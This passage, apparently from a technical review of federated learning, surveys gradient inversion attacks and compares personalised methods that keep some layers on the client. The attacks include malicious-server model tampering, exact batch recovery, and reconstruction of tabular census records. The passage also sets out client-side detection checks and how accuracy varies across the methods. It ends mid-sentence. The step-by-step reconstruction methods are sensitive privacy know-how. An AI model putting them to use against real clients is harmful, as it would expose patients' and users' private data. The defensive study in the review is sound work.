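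If clients send their running averages to the server, it can often calculate the batch statistics exactly. The usual rule keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the batch's value. If the server sent out a mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's mean must be $10 \times 2.3 - 9 \times 2.0 = 5.0$. Valadi and colleagues used this calculation to strengthen their attack. The calculation is exact only when the client takes a single step, and clients don't have to send the averages.

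### Guo and colleagues' three classes

Guo and colleagues divide attacks into three classes and assess each. They consider the most practical to be the class that searches for data whose gradient matches the client's, because the server needs nothing extra, but they find its results unsatisfactory.

Guo and colleagues' second class of attacks uses generators, and they conclude that it poses little threat. One such attack searches a generator's inputs. When they gave it random noise instead of the client's gradient, it still produced plausible pictures of the right class, as long as it had the correct label. Most of the content therefore came from the label and the generator. Another attack adjusts the generator's parameters, and it worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which modern models rarely use. Guo and colleagues also doubt that a server would have the training images that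 Wu and colleagues' learned inversion needs, although a few hundred relevant images helped it considerably in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Attacks in the third class calculate inputs exactly with the help of a malicious server. Guo and colleagues find these attacks accurate but easy for clients to detect. Their finding doesn't cover exact attacks by a passive server, which clients can't detect because the server sends out an unaltered model.

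### Modern classifiers and object detectors

Valadi and colleagues mostly gave the attacker the easiest conditions, with one image, one training step and a known label. They also looked for especially vulnerable images and repeated each attack with many settings. If an attack fails under these conditions, that is stronger evidence of safety than if it fails on a large batch.

Valadi and colleagues first checked that their attack worked, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images and two versions of an 18-layer ResNet with the same depth and width but a different order of normalisation. The reconstructions kept recognisable content when normalisation came before each convolution. When it came after, they did so only if the client trained in inference mode. They suggest that inference mode helps the attacker because the rescaling done by normalisation no longer depends on the private input, which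 makes the gradient a simpler function of that input.

The mode also mattered for object detectors, which locate and label several objects in a picture. The attack failed on all three detectors in training mode. In inference mode it recovered faint structure from the smallest, YOLOv8-nano, but people don't normally train that model this way. The attack also needed more than single-precision arithmetic, because its objective differed by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. In single precision, the search returned a uniform picture. Some attacks in other studies may also have failed only because of low precision.

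Valadi and colleagues then attacked five classifiers trained on ImageNet at full resolution. The attack produced a partial reconstruction, with coarse shapes and colours, only from Swin-T, a transformer that processes images in small windows. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that result almost entirely to noise. The attack recovered only traces of colour from ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T, and almost nothing from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. When they adapted Swin-T and SwinV2-T to small CIFAR-10 images, however, both became fully vulnerable. An attack's result on either the original or the adapted version of a model is therefore a poor guide to its result on the other.

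To find out why attacks fail, the authors built a cheap test that needs the true image:

1. Start from random noise and move towards the true image in small steps.
2. At each step, measure how much the attacker's objective falls.
3. Compare this with the fall from ten random steps of the same length.
4. Count how often a random step does better.

For the three detectors in training mode, a random step beat a step towards the client's image between 88% and 97% of the time, so a search that starts from noise would not be guided towards that image. For ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T on CIFAR-10, the step towards the client's image nearly always won, but the full attack still failed, so the test can rule out success but can't guarantee it.

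The study used only one target image per setting, and the researchers chose the ImageNet image because it was vulnerable on Swin-T. They excluded attackers with learned knowledge of images and tested no tabular models, the kind used in the Swedish pilot. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks and low resolutions, similar to the configurations they found vulnerable.

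### A stronger search

Fan and colleagues offer a different explanation for failure, which is that the search stops too early. On a small network, the older search ended with a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, while the real image with visible noise added had a distance below 0.1. Many researchers had assumed that noisy reconstructions were different pictures that produce the same gradient as the real one, but these distances show that the search had not reached a solution.

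The FedLeak attack changes the search in two ways. It matches only the half of the gradient entries that are largest in the dummy gradient, on the grounds that small entries mostly add noise to the search. It also computes the slope of the objective at the current guess and slightly further along, then blends the two. If the slopes point in opposite directions, the next step would overshoot, and blending them shortens it. The attack did about as well with only the largest fifth of the entries visible as with the full gradient, but it did very badly with only the smallest fifth.

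The server in these tests doesn't know the batch statistics and has to infer the labels. Fan and colleagues surveyed published and industrial systems to choose the other conditions, such as batches of 16 to 64 images and pretrained models. On batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, with a 10-layer ResNet and one local step, FedLeak scored 23.1 dB, compared with 10.3 dB for Geiping and colleagues' search. On ImageNet, FedLeak scored 20.1 dB for batches of 16 and 19.0 dB for batches of 64.

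Local training weakened it. The next table shows results on the tissue images, where each step used a batch of 16:

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLeak | 18.4 dB | 16.7 dB | 15.6 dB | 14.3 dB | 13.6 dB |
| Geiping and colleagues' search | 8.8 dB | 8.4 dB | 8.5 dB | 8.3 dB | 8.6 dB |

Twelve steps amount to one pass through a client's 200 images. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions at that point with the originals and judged that 20.4% showed strongly overlapping content, compared with 0.35% for the best rival attack. A hospital would hardly accept having one image in five exposed, even if the average reconstruction was poor. Taking 12 steps also reduced the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%.

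### Do the studies contradict each other?

Much of the disagreement comes from different test conditions. Fan and colleagues mainly attacked a small ResNet, while Valadi and colleagues focused on larger and newer designs. Fan and colleagues list eight conditions that affect an attack, but they omit the choice between training and inference mode, which decided the outcome for one of the ResNets that Valadi and colleagues tested.

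Results conflict most clearly for vision transformers. Valadi and colleagues got almost pure noise from ViT-B/16 with a single ImageNet photograph, while Fan and colleagues scored 15.6 dB on a vision transformer with 32 tissue images. Fan and colleagues' stronger search may explain the difference. Tissue images also have similar colours and textures, so a reconstruction could reach a moderate score without showing much of a particular patient's sample.

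The papers also disagree about why searches fail. Valadi and colleagues conclude that the gradient doesn't expose the input in a form that matching can extract. But their test shows only that their objective, the cosine distance, doesn't usefully guide a search that starts from noise. The true image still matches the gradient exactly, so a search with a better objective might find it. The test therefore leaves open whether FedLeak would succeed on the same models.

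Guo and colleagues found that their attack did worse on a ResNet-50 with one image than on a ResNet-18 with 64. FedLeak, by contrast, did better on deeper and wider ResNets, gaining 1.2 dB between 10 and 34 layers with batches of 32. A larger network gives the attacker more numbers to match but makes the search harder, so larger networks may be easier to attack if the search is strong enough.

Results for repeated labels also conflict. FedLeak scored 18.8 dB on clients with a single class of tissue image and 17.7 dB on clients with all five, so a client can't rely on having similar images for protection. But a batch of 32 images from five classes already contains many repeats, so these tests cover a much narrower range of label repetition than Guo and colleagues' tests with a batch of four.

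The evidence of risk is strong when a client sends one gradient from a small convolutional network. It is weaker when the client first trains for a full pass over its local data, and weakest for large modern models, where no passive attacker in these studies recovered clear photographs.

### Servers that alter the model

A malicious server can avoid the search by making individual examples separable in the averaged gradient. In the *Robbing the Fed* attack (Fowl et al., 2022), the server inserts a fully connected layer at the start of the network. Every unit in this layer measures the same property of an image, such as its brightness, but has a different threshold.

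Suppose a batch holds images with brightness 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7. A unit with a threshold of 0.4 is active for the last two, and a unit with a threshold of 0.6 only for the last. If the layers above treat both units alike, the server can subtract the second unit's gradients from the first's, leaving only the contribution of the 0.45 image. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient returns that image exactly. With 1,000 thresholds and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 images from CIFAR-10 and 61 of 64 from ImageNet.

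Other attacks keep the architecture and change only the parameters. In the "fishing" attack of Wen and colleagues, the server alters the model's head so that it has little confidence in one chosen class. An image of that class then produces a gradient so large that it dominates the average, and the server inverts the average as if it came from a single image. Guo and colleagues found that batch size made no difference to this attack, though larger images and deeper networks still weakened it.

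### Exact recovery from large batches

Two papers from 2026 extend exact recovery to much larger batches in fully connected networks. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) starts with ReLU units that are active for only one example. The server recovers that example by dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient. It then tries each possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label fits, the candidate is a blend of several examples and the server discards it. If a label fits, the server calculates the example's contribution to the gradient and subtracts it. Some units that were active for two examples now have only one left, so the server can repeat the process.

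The attack works even when the server is passive. On a two-layer network with 1,000 units and random initial parameters, it recovered 99.7% of ImageNet images in batches of 64 and 94.7% in batches of 128, but only 17.5% in batches of 256. Unusual images are the easiest to recover because they activate units that few other images do. On MNIST, it recovered 48% of images in batches of 64 and 2% in batches of 128.

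A malicious server can keep the process going by choosing the units' biases so that some units respond to one example, others to two, and so on. For batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images, this raised recovery from 21.5% to 99.9%, using one batch of similar images to set the biases. The attack still needs a fully connected first layer and a single gradient, and the paper leaves convolutional first layers and FedAvg to future work.

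Tabular models fit these conditions better, and they are the main target of the attack in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can see whether a reconstructed photograph looks right, but can't tell by looking whether a row of numbers about someone's income is a real record or a blend of several. In this attack, a malicious server gives every first-layer unit the same weights and spaces out the biases, which divides the records into slices, much like the brightness thresholds. It then divides the occupied slices further in each round.

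To check whether a slice holds one record, the server also changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes how strongly each record contributes to the gradient. A slice that holds only record $a$ might contribute $2a$ in one round and $4a$ in the next, which are multiples of each other. If it holds both $a$ and $b$, it might contribute $2a + 3b$ and then $4a + b$, which are not multiples.

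On a client with 2,048 census income records, the attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds with no false records. An earlier attack by the same group needed 20 rounds, even when given the smallest gap between records in advance. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack requires a client that computes one gradient over all its data and takes part in many rounds. A phone would rarely do that, but two healthcare providers training a model together would normally join every round.

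### Whether clients can detect the changes

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) argues that attacks by malicious servers can't be both effective and hard to detect. Inserted layers are the easiest to catch, because common training software either reports an error or ignores the extra parameters when they don't match the client's own copy of the model. Clients can also look for convolutional filters that pass the image through unchanged, or for one example whose gradient is much larger than the others. The gradient check catches the fishing attack but misses *Robbing the Fed*, which separates many examples at once instead of magnifying one.

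The hardest case is SEER, a 2024 attack in which the server trains the model together with a secret decoder, so the parameters look like the result of ordinary training. The decoder extracts one image that stands out within the batch, such as the darkest, and succeeds more than 90% of the time with batches of 512. Wang and Li point out that this depends on batch normalisation, which links the gradients of all the images in a batch. They calculate that without this link, the chance of isolating exactly one image falls to about 37%. Many newer models use other kinds of normalisation, and several local steps would overwrite the server's changes. This argument is mostly theoretical, and many deployed networks still use batch normalisation.

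Wang and Li also propose a general check. Before real training, the client takes five trial steps on 128 of its examples and tracks the mean, spread and largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually target. If any of these values jumps suddenly, the client treats the model as suspicious. In a normal ResNet-18, the largest deviation scores stayed below 4,000, while the fishing attack pushed some to nearly $10^{11}$. The check took less than a second on a desktop with a powerful graphics card and would take longer on a phone.

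The two 2026 attacks appeared after this check. Diana and colleagues' version should be easy to spot, since a normal layer wouldn't have a thousand units with identical weights, but they assume that clients don't inspect the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's malicious server can leave the weights random and change only the biases, which is less conspicuous. Their passive attack doesn't change the model at all, so a client that inspects it would find nothing wrong.

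## Methods that keep layers on the client, and their accuracy

The attacks described so far work on an update that covers every layer. The idea of sending only part of an update is older than federated averaging. Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed it in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015), as a way for organisations such as hospitals to train a network together while each decides how much of its gradient to reveal. Each participant repeats four steps:

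1. It downloads the latest values of some or all parameters from a server.
2. It trains on its own data.
3. It picks a small fraction of the resulting changes, either the largest ones or a random choice among those above a threshold.
4. It uploads these, and the server adds them to its stored parameters without waiting for anyone else.

On MNIST, participants who uploaded 1% of their changes reached nearly 99% accuracy, while those who trained alone reached about 93%.

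In the digit classifier, 1% of the parameters is about 2,000 numbers, still more than the 784 pixels of an image. The selected parameters also change from one upload to the next, so the server can eventually receive changes to every part of the network. Phong and colleagues published their 2017 division formula as a criticism of this scheme. If a client trains on one image, dividing a single first-layer weight gradient by the matching bias gradient gives the value of one pixel.

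### Withholding layers for accuracy

Most later methods always withhold the same whole layers, mainly to improve accuracy on clients whose data differ. In *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*, Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) introduced FedPer, which keeps the head on the client. They list privacy leakage among the open problems of federated learning but address only differences in data. Jourdan and colleagues later tested whether FedPer also hampers membership and attribute inference.

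The clearest example in the FedPer paper is a set of Flickr photographs that people rated for beauty from 1 to 5. Two people can rate the same photograph differently, so no single model can be right for both. With 30 raters as clients, a small network trained by FedAvg did little better than random guessing, and FedPer did clearly better.

A simpler case shows why averaging the head can fail. Suppose that two clients' feature extractors produce the same number $z$ for an input, but the right answer is $z$ for one client and $-z$ for the other. The best common head multiplies $z$ by zero, so it predicts zero for both clients and is wrong for both. With their own heads, which multiply by $1$ and $-1$, both clients are always right. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, work out the general case for linear models with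 $n$ clients. The lowest error a common model can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|B^*(\bar w^* - w_i^*)\big\|^2$$

where $B^*$ is the true feature extractor, $w_i^*$ is the head that suits client $i$ and $\bar w^*$ is the average of those heads. The error grows as the clients' ideal heads move apart. The feature extractor suffers too. In the example, a common head of zero ignores $z$, so training can't discover that $z$ matters.

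FedRep, by Collins and colleagues, also wasn't built to hide data. In the version they analyse mathematically, each client starts by sending the server the sum of $y^2 x x^\top$ over its examples, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its label. They state that this does not compromise privacy, but if a client has only one example, the matrix reveals the input up to its scale and sign. In their experiments, FedRep worked equally well from a random start, without this step.

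### What each method sends, and in what order it trains

| Method | Client keeps | Client sends | Local training | Does the server have a complete model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPer | Head, sometimes with a few layers below it | Everything else | Both parts together | No |
| FedRep | Head | Feature extractor | Head first, then feature extractor | No |
| LG-FedAvg | Lower layers | Upper layers | Both parts together | Only if clients also send their lower layers |
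| FedBN | Batch normalisation layers | Everything else | All layers together | No |
| FedPart | Nothing permanently | Usually one layer per round | Only the layer it will send | Yes |

A round of FedPer differs from a round of FedAvg only in what travels:

1. The server sends out the common feature extractor.
2. Each client attaches the head it kept from its previous round, or a random one if this is its first.
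3. The client trains both parts together for several passes over its data.
4. It sends back the feature extractor and stores the head.
5. The server averages the feature extractors, weighted by the amount of data each client has.

Arivazhagan and colleagues also tried keeping the head and up to three blocks of layers below it on the client. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of blocks. Keeping the head and one block worked best on CIFAR-10, and keeping the head alone worked best on CIFAR-100. These results give no reason to expect that withholding more layers for privacy will also improve accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell when a single linear layer replaced the shared layers, so the shared layers did matter.

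FedRep changes step 3. The client first trains the head for ten passes over its data with the feature extractor fixed, then trains the feature extractor for one to five passes with the head fixed. Because the head is small, ten passes bring it close to the best head for the current features, so the feature extractor's update corrects the features rather than the errors of a stale head. Arivazhagan and colleagues had earlier tested training the withheld layers alone for one pass before each round of joint training. This helped on CIFAR-100 but made no noticeable difference on the Flickr photographs.

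Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, analysed both orders mathematically and found conditions under which one converges faster.

LG-FedAvg, from *Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), reverses the split by keeping the lower layers on the client and averaging the upper ones, so each client turns its own kind of input into features that a common head can use. Each client trains both parts together on every batch, then sends only the upper layers, which reduces communication.

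When clients train their lower layers separately, only the shared head pushes those layers to produce the same features. Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments avoid much of this difficulty because they begin with 1,200 or 1,800 rounds of ordinary FedAvg, followed by 100 rounds of LG-FedAvg. The server therefore received the complete update in more than 90% of rounds.

FedBN withholds much less. Clients never send their batch normalisation layers, and all other layers are trained and averaged as in FedAvg. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed *FedBN* for cases such as hospitals that treat similar patients but use different scanners. Suppose the same tissue has an average brightness of 0.3 on one scanner and 0.6 on another. If batch normalisation subtracted the common average of 0.45 from both, one hospital's images would come out too dark and the other's too bright. Subtracting each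 hospital's own average centres both sets of images on zero.

Li and colleagues prove that FedBN converges at least as fast as FedAvg for a two-layer network when each client takes one local step. Convergence speed depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares every pair of training examples. In FedBN's matrix, the entries for pairs from different clients are zero, which can't lower the smallest eigenvalue. FedBN also beat FedAvg in their experiments on one benchmark and three real-world datasets.

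FedBN withholds very little from the server. A convolutional layer with 256 input channels and 256 filters of 3 by 3 weights has about 590,000 weights, while the normalisation layer after it, which stays on the client, has about 1,000 numbers. Those numbers do include the running averages from which Valadi and colleagues calculated a batch's statistics.

### Sending one layer at a time

FedPart, introduced in *Why Go Full?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also sends partial updates, but it withholds no layer permanently and is meant to produce a better common model. Wang and colleagues noticed that training steps suddenly become larger after each round of averaging. They attribute this to averaging each layer across clients, which disrupts how a client's layers adapted to one another during local training. If only one layer changes in a round, it has to fit the others, which stay the same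 on every client.

In their main experiments, on an 8-layer ResNet, training starts with five rounds of complete updates. The clients then train and send one layer at a time, from lowest to highest, spending two rounds on each. The network has ten trainable groups of parameters, so this takes 20 rounds. Five more rounds of complete updates follow, and the cycle repeats. The clients send 28% as much data as they would with FedAvg.

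Over one cycle, the server receives an update for every layer, and in five of every 25 rounds it receives all of them. In the other rounds, the layers it doesn't receive are frozen at values it knows. Wang and colleagues argue that a smaller message leaks less, but their argument applies to one round at a time. The complete rounds also help accuracy, which fell from 33.6% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100 without the five at the start.

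### Accuracy on each client's own data

Researchers usually test personalised methods by evaluating each client's model on data like its own and averaging the results over clients. *FedSPC* (Menon, Prehofer and colleagues, 2026) compared the main methods this way on CIFAR-100, with ten clients that all took part in each of 100 rounds. Each class was divided among the clients in random proportions, and a parameter $\alpha$ controlled how uneven the division was. At $\alpha = 0.01$, nearly all images of a class go to one client, so clients have about ten of the 100 classes on average. At $\alpha = 1.0$, most clients have some images of most classes.

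The table shows accuracy in per cent for a 34-layer ResNet.

| Method | Very different data (α = 0.01) | Different data (α = 0.1) | Fairly similar data (α = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 47.5 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
| FedPer | 83.9 | 75.2 | 57.9 |
| FedRep | 72.3 | 69.5 | 54.8 |
| LG-FedAvg | 79.4 | 64.8 | 38.1 |
| FedBABU | 84.4 | 78.8 | 68.2 |

When clients' data differ strongly, all the methods that personalise layers beat FedAvg by a wide margin, but when the data are fairly similar, FedPer, FedRep and LG-FedAvg all do worse than FedAvg. A client that withholds its head has to train it on its own 5,000 or so images, which is about 50 per class if the classes are evenly spread, whereas an averaged head would benefit from 500 per class. LG-FedAvg loses most because clients train whole feature extractors alone. Arivazhagan and colleagues had earlier found that FedPer's lead over FedAvg shrank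 as clients' data became more alike.

The loss can be much larger on other networks. On a vision transformer at $\alpha = 1.0$, FedAvg scored 52.1% and the three methods that withhold layers scored between 30.8% and 32.1%. FedPer and FedRep beat FedAvg on a third network, VGG-11, even when clients had similar data. But FedAvg's accuracy on VGG-11 fell as the clients' data became more alike, although it rose on the other networks, so something else may have gone wrong in those runs.

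FedBABU, which scored highest in every column of the table, does not withhold its head during federated training. It freezes the head at random initial values, the same for every client, and each client trains its own head only at the end. The server therefore has the head that clients used to compute their updates. Using the same head also makes clients' updates to the shared layers less likely to conflict.

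Menon and colleagues tried to correct that pull with a method called FedSPC. It estimates how far each client's data and private layers pull the shared layers away from the average direction, and subtracts that pull during local training. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it raised FedRep's accuracy from 72.3% to 84.5%. Much of FedRep's shortfall there therefore came from how the shared layers were trained, and was not an unavoidable result of withholding the head.

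### How much of the gain comes from withholding

A comparison with plain FedAvg exaggerates the benefit of withholding layers, because a FedAvg client can also adapt the finished model to its own data. Collins and colleagues tested this option by having each client train only the head for ten passes after 100 or more rounds of ordinary FedAvg. They also tested clients that trained alone. The last column shows results for FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, from which they used ten letters. Accuracy is again in per cent, on each client's own kind of data.

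| | CIFAR-10, 100 clients | CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients | CIFAR-100, 100 clients | FEMNIST, 150 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes per client | 2 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Training images per client | 500 | 50 | 500 | 148 on average |
| Training alone | 89.8 | 78.3 | 41.3 | 60.9 |
| FedAvg | 42.7 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 51.6 |
| FedAvg, then own head | 87.7 | 82.0 | 55.4 | 72.4 |
| LG-FedAvg | 84.1 | 77.5 | 38.8 | 62.1 |
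| FedPer | 87.1 | 81.7 | 55.7 | 76.9 |
| FedRep | 87.7 | 83.3 | 56.1 | 78.6 |

In the first column, FedRep is more than twice as accurate as FedAvg, but a client training alone is more accurate than either. Distinguishing two kinds of image is easy enough that 500 images suffice, and the other 99 clients contribute nothing useful.

FedAvg with a head trained afterwards comes within 1.3 points of FedRep in all three CIFAR columns and falls clearly behind only on the handwritten letters. So most of the improvement over plain FedAvg comes from giving each client its own head, whether or not the client withheld it during training. A client that withholds the head for privacy loses almost no accuracy compared with one that shares every layer and adapts the head at the end.

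LG-FedAvg did worse than training alone in three of the four columns. Liang and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, where LG-FedAvg reached 91.1% accuracy and training alone reached 87.9%. Collins and colleagues left out the long initial period of FedAvg and averaged accuracy over the last ten rounds, whereas Liang and colleagues had taken each client's best score at any point in training. The result without the FedAvg period is the relevant one for privacy, because the client withholds its lower layers throughout training only when that period is left out.

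The methods' ranking also changes between studies. FedRep beats FedPer in all four columns above but trails it by more than 11 points in Menon and colleagues' ResNet test with very different data. *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports FedRep as the best existing personalised method on CIFAR-100, with 61.5% accuracy for 20 clients that each had only some of the classes. A difference of a few points between two ways of withholding the head is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

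The slides for *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* compare input layers, output layers and adapters on next-word prediction, speech recognition and landmark detection, and conclude that the best layers to keep on the client depend on how the clients differ. Layers near the input are the best choice when clients' scanners produce different images, and the head is the best choice when people judge the same photograph differently.

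### Accuracy on everyone's data

High accuracy on a client's own data may only mean that the client's task is easy. Menon and colleagues trained the same ResNet on all the data in one place, and it reached 79.6%. FedPer, which never pools the data, scored 83.9% at $\alpha = 0.01$ because each client mostly had to choose among about ten classes, while the pooled model had to choose among 100. *FedHiP* (2025) points out that making clients' data more different also changes their local test sets, which raises the scores of personalised methods.

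Accuracy can also mean how well a model does on the data of all clients together. Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025), in *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measured both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. They tested FedAvg's common model, the same model after each client had trained it for five more passes over its own data, and a model that each client trained alone.

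| Clients' data | Model | Accuracy on own data | Accuracy on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes each | Common model | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| | After local training | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| | Trained alone | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Uneven mix of classes | Common model | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| | After local training | 64.9% | 49.6% |
| | Trained alone | 48.4% | 31.3% |

When each client had only two of the ten equally common classes, five passes of local training cost its model practically all ability to recognise the other eight. The apparent near-tripling of accuracy, to 88.0%, applies only to the client's own two classes, which make up a fifth of the data. A model that got everything else wrong would score 17.6% overall, almost exactly the 17.5% that Hussaini and colleagues measured.

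The milder case is more deceptive because its gain is small enough to be believable. Accuracy rises by 2.6 points on the client's own data but falls by 12.7 points on everyone's data, so reporting only the first number would make the result look like an improvement.

The accuracy loss arises in the head. For a class that the client never sees, the derivative of the training loss with respect to that class's output is always positive, so every training step pushes the output down. In FedAvg, averaging partly reverses this because other clients have that class. The server does not average a withheld head, so the effect can continue throughout training.

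Hussaini and colleagues trained all the layers locally and didn't test FedPer or FedRep, so the accuracy loss for those methods may differ. It is also hard to measure, because the server never receives the heads and so has no complete model to test. Liang and colleagues built a common version of LG-FedAvg that scored 58.0% on CIFAR-10 images from unknown clients, about the same as FedAvg's 59.0%. To build it, every client had to send its lower layers to the server once, at the end of training, so those layers were no longer secret.

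FedPart is easier to judge because every client ends with the same model, which Wang and colleagues tested on a balanced set of all classes. They used 40 clients with similar data. With an 18-layer ResNet after three cycles, FedPart was more accurate than FedAvg on CIFAR-100 (33.4% against 32.0%) and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes (17.1% against 13.7%), but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (59.2% against 61.7%). With an 8-layer ResNet and moderately different data ($\alpha = 1$), it was more accurate on all three datasets, by one to about three and a half percentage points. These gains are small, and the models are weak by current standards.

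Whether accuracy on everyone's data matters depends on the use. A phone keyboard only has to predict its owner's next word. But if a hospital trains its own head on data with no cases of a rare disease, the model may misdiagnose the first patient who has it, even though other hospitals in the federation could have helped train the model to recognise the disease.

### Clients with little data and new clients

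A client with little data gains most from sharing. In Collins and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, training alone was more accurate than FedRep when each client had 500 images (89.8% against 87.7%), but less accurate when each had 50 (78.3% against 83.3%).

Liang and colleagues derived the balance between sharing and training alone for linear models. Suppose that $M$ clients each have $N$ examples and a model has $d$ parameters. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise in the labels and $\rho^2$ the variation between clients' true parameters. The expected errors are

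$$\text{alone: } \frac{d}{N}\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{common model: } \frac{M-1}{M}\rho^2 + \frac{d}{MN}\sigma^2$$

When a client trains alone, the noise in its few examples causes error. A common model averages most of the noise away but can't fit the differences between clients. The common model has lower error whenever $\rho^2$ is smaller than $d\sigma^2/N$. With 100 clients, 20 parameters, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho^2 = 0.1$, a client with 500 examples has an error of 0.04 when it trains alone and about 0.1 with the common model. With 50 examples, the error from training alone rises to 0.4, while the common model's barely changes.

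The formula also suggests that a client with little data would lose less accuracy by withholding layers with fewer parameters, since the error from training a part alone grows with its number of parameters. In the digit classifier, withholding the first layer instead of the head would mean the client had to train 78 times as many parameters alone.

A client that joins a FedPer or FedRep federation after training receives a feature extractor but no head, so it can't make predictions until it trains one on labelled examples. Collins and colleagues tested this by training on handwritten letters and then adding 100 new clients with digits. Each new client had 500 labelled images to train a head, and FedRep's features gave better results than those of the six other methods they compared. FedAvg would give a new client a working model immediately, even if the client had no labelled data.

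Withholding the lower layers can help when a new client's inputs differ from those of existing clients. Liang and colleagues trained models on ordinary digits, then added a client whose digits were rotated by 90 degrees. When that client continued training the FedAvg model, accuracy reached 91.8% on rotated digits but fell to 32.0% on ordinary ones. With LG-FedAvg, the new client first trained its own lower layers to handle the rotation, and accuracy was 92.9% on rotated digits and 96.6% on ordinary ones.

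Clients also have to store their withheld layers permanently, which *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) lists as a disadvantage of FedPer. A withheld layer also improves only when its owner takes part. In McMahan and colleagues' 20-round digit experiment, the average client took part twice. If those clients had withheld their heads, each head would have had, on average, two short periods of training, and the shared layers would have changed during the long gap between them. Ten hospitals that join every round would hardly notice this problem, but it could be serious for millions of phones.

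## Reconstruction when some layers are withheld

Most methods that keep layers on the client aim to improve accuracy, but the choice of layers also determines what a curious server can learn from an update. If a client withholds the head, the server doesn't have the head's parameters and can't read the labels from the head's gradient, but it still receives the gradients of the lower layers, which are nearest the image. If the client withholds the lower layers instead, the server can often calculate the features that reach the shared layers, but it doesn't know how the client computed those features from the image.

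Few researchers have tried gradient inversion on FedPer, FedRep or LG-FedAvg. Most of the evidence comes from similar settings, in which clients encrypt or freeze some layers or send a different selection in each round. The table gives predictions of how well the main attacks on full updates would work when some layers are withheld, based on what each attack needs.

| Attack | Client withholds the head | Client withholds the lower layers |
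|---|---|---|
| Dividing gradients in a fully connected layer | Recovers the image if the network starts with such a layer | Recovers features only |
| Solving convolutional layers one at a time | Can't start unless another fully connected layer is shared | Stops at the lowest shared layer |
| Searching for an input with the same gradient | Has to allow for an unknown head | Has to guess the feature extractor |
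| Reading labels from the head | Fails | Works |
| Inserting a layer of thresholds (malicious server) | Recovers images | Recovers features only |
| Altering the head to single out one image (malicious server) | Fails, because the client uses its own head | Singles out one image's features |

### Withholding the head

For a single image, the head influences the gradients of the other layers only through a short list of numbers. Let $h_1, \dots, h_M$ be the features that enter the head, and let $\delta_m$ be the rate at which the loss rises with feature $h_m$. The gradient of any shared parameter $\theta$ is then

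$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta_m\, \frac{\partial h_m}{\partial \theta}$$

In the digit classifier, $M$ is 200. The head's 2,010 parameters and the label therefore matter to the server only through 200 rates.

A server could attach a random head and search for the image as before. That head would give the wrong rates, so the dummy gradient wouldn't match the client's even if the dummy image were perfect. A better attack would search for the 200 rates together with the 784 pixels. The two shared layers supply 197,200 gradient entries for these 984 unknowns, but that doesn't guarantee that the search succeeds.

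In this network the server could even skip the guessing. The bias gradient of a second-layer unit is the rate at which the loss rises with that unit's sum, and for an active ReLU unit this equals $\delta_m$. An inactive unit passes nothing to the layers below. The update therefore reveals the head's entire effect on the shared gradients, and the server can test a dummy image against the update without knowing the head or the label. Batches make this harder, because the bias gradient gives only the average rate over the images. In a convolutional layer it also sums the rates over all positions.

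The server also has the shared feature extractor, so it could train a substitute head on labelled public images. The substitute would work poorly for a client whose head has adapted to unusual data. The server could instead use learned inversion, training a network on gradients from simulated clients that also withhold their heads. Wu and colleagues used learned inversion to break defences based on gradient compression, which had stopped earlier attacks.

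*The More, the Better* (2021), a study of clients that jointly learn to detect domain names generated by malware, is more reassuring. It argues that inversion is a minor threat when clients share only the feature extractor, because inversion works badly on complex models and an attacker would need the client's feature vectors, which the client doesn't send. The second reason applies to an attacker who inverts a trained model by matching its outputs, but a server that holds one client's gradient doesn't need the feature vectors, as the digit classifier shows. The study makes this argument without reporting any attack.

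### Reading patches from a vision transformer

When the model is a vision transformer, the server has another way to recover the input without the head. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector with one linear layer, the patch embedding. It adds a learned vector for each patch's position to that patch's vector and feeds the sums into a self-attention layer, which combines information from different patches.

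Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, found that the position vectors give the attack away. Call the input of the self-attention layer $z$. Because $z$ is the patch vector plus the position vector, the loss changes with the position vector at exactly the rate at which it changes with $z$. The position vectors are parameters, so the client sends this rate in its gradient. If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the attention layer's three input weight matrices, the gradients satisfy

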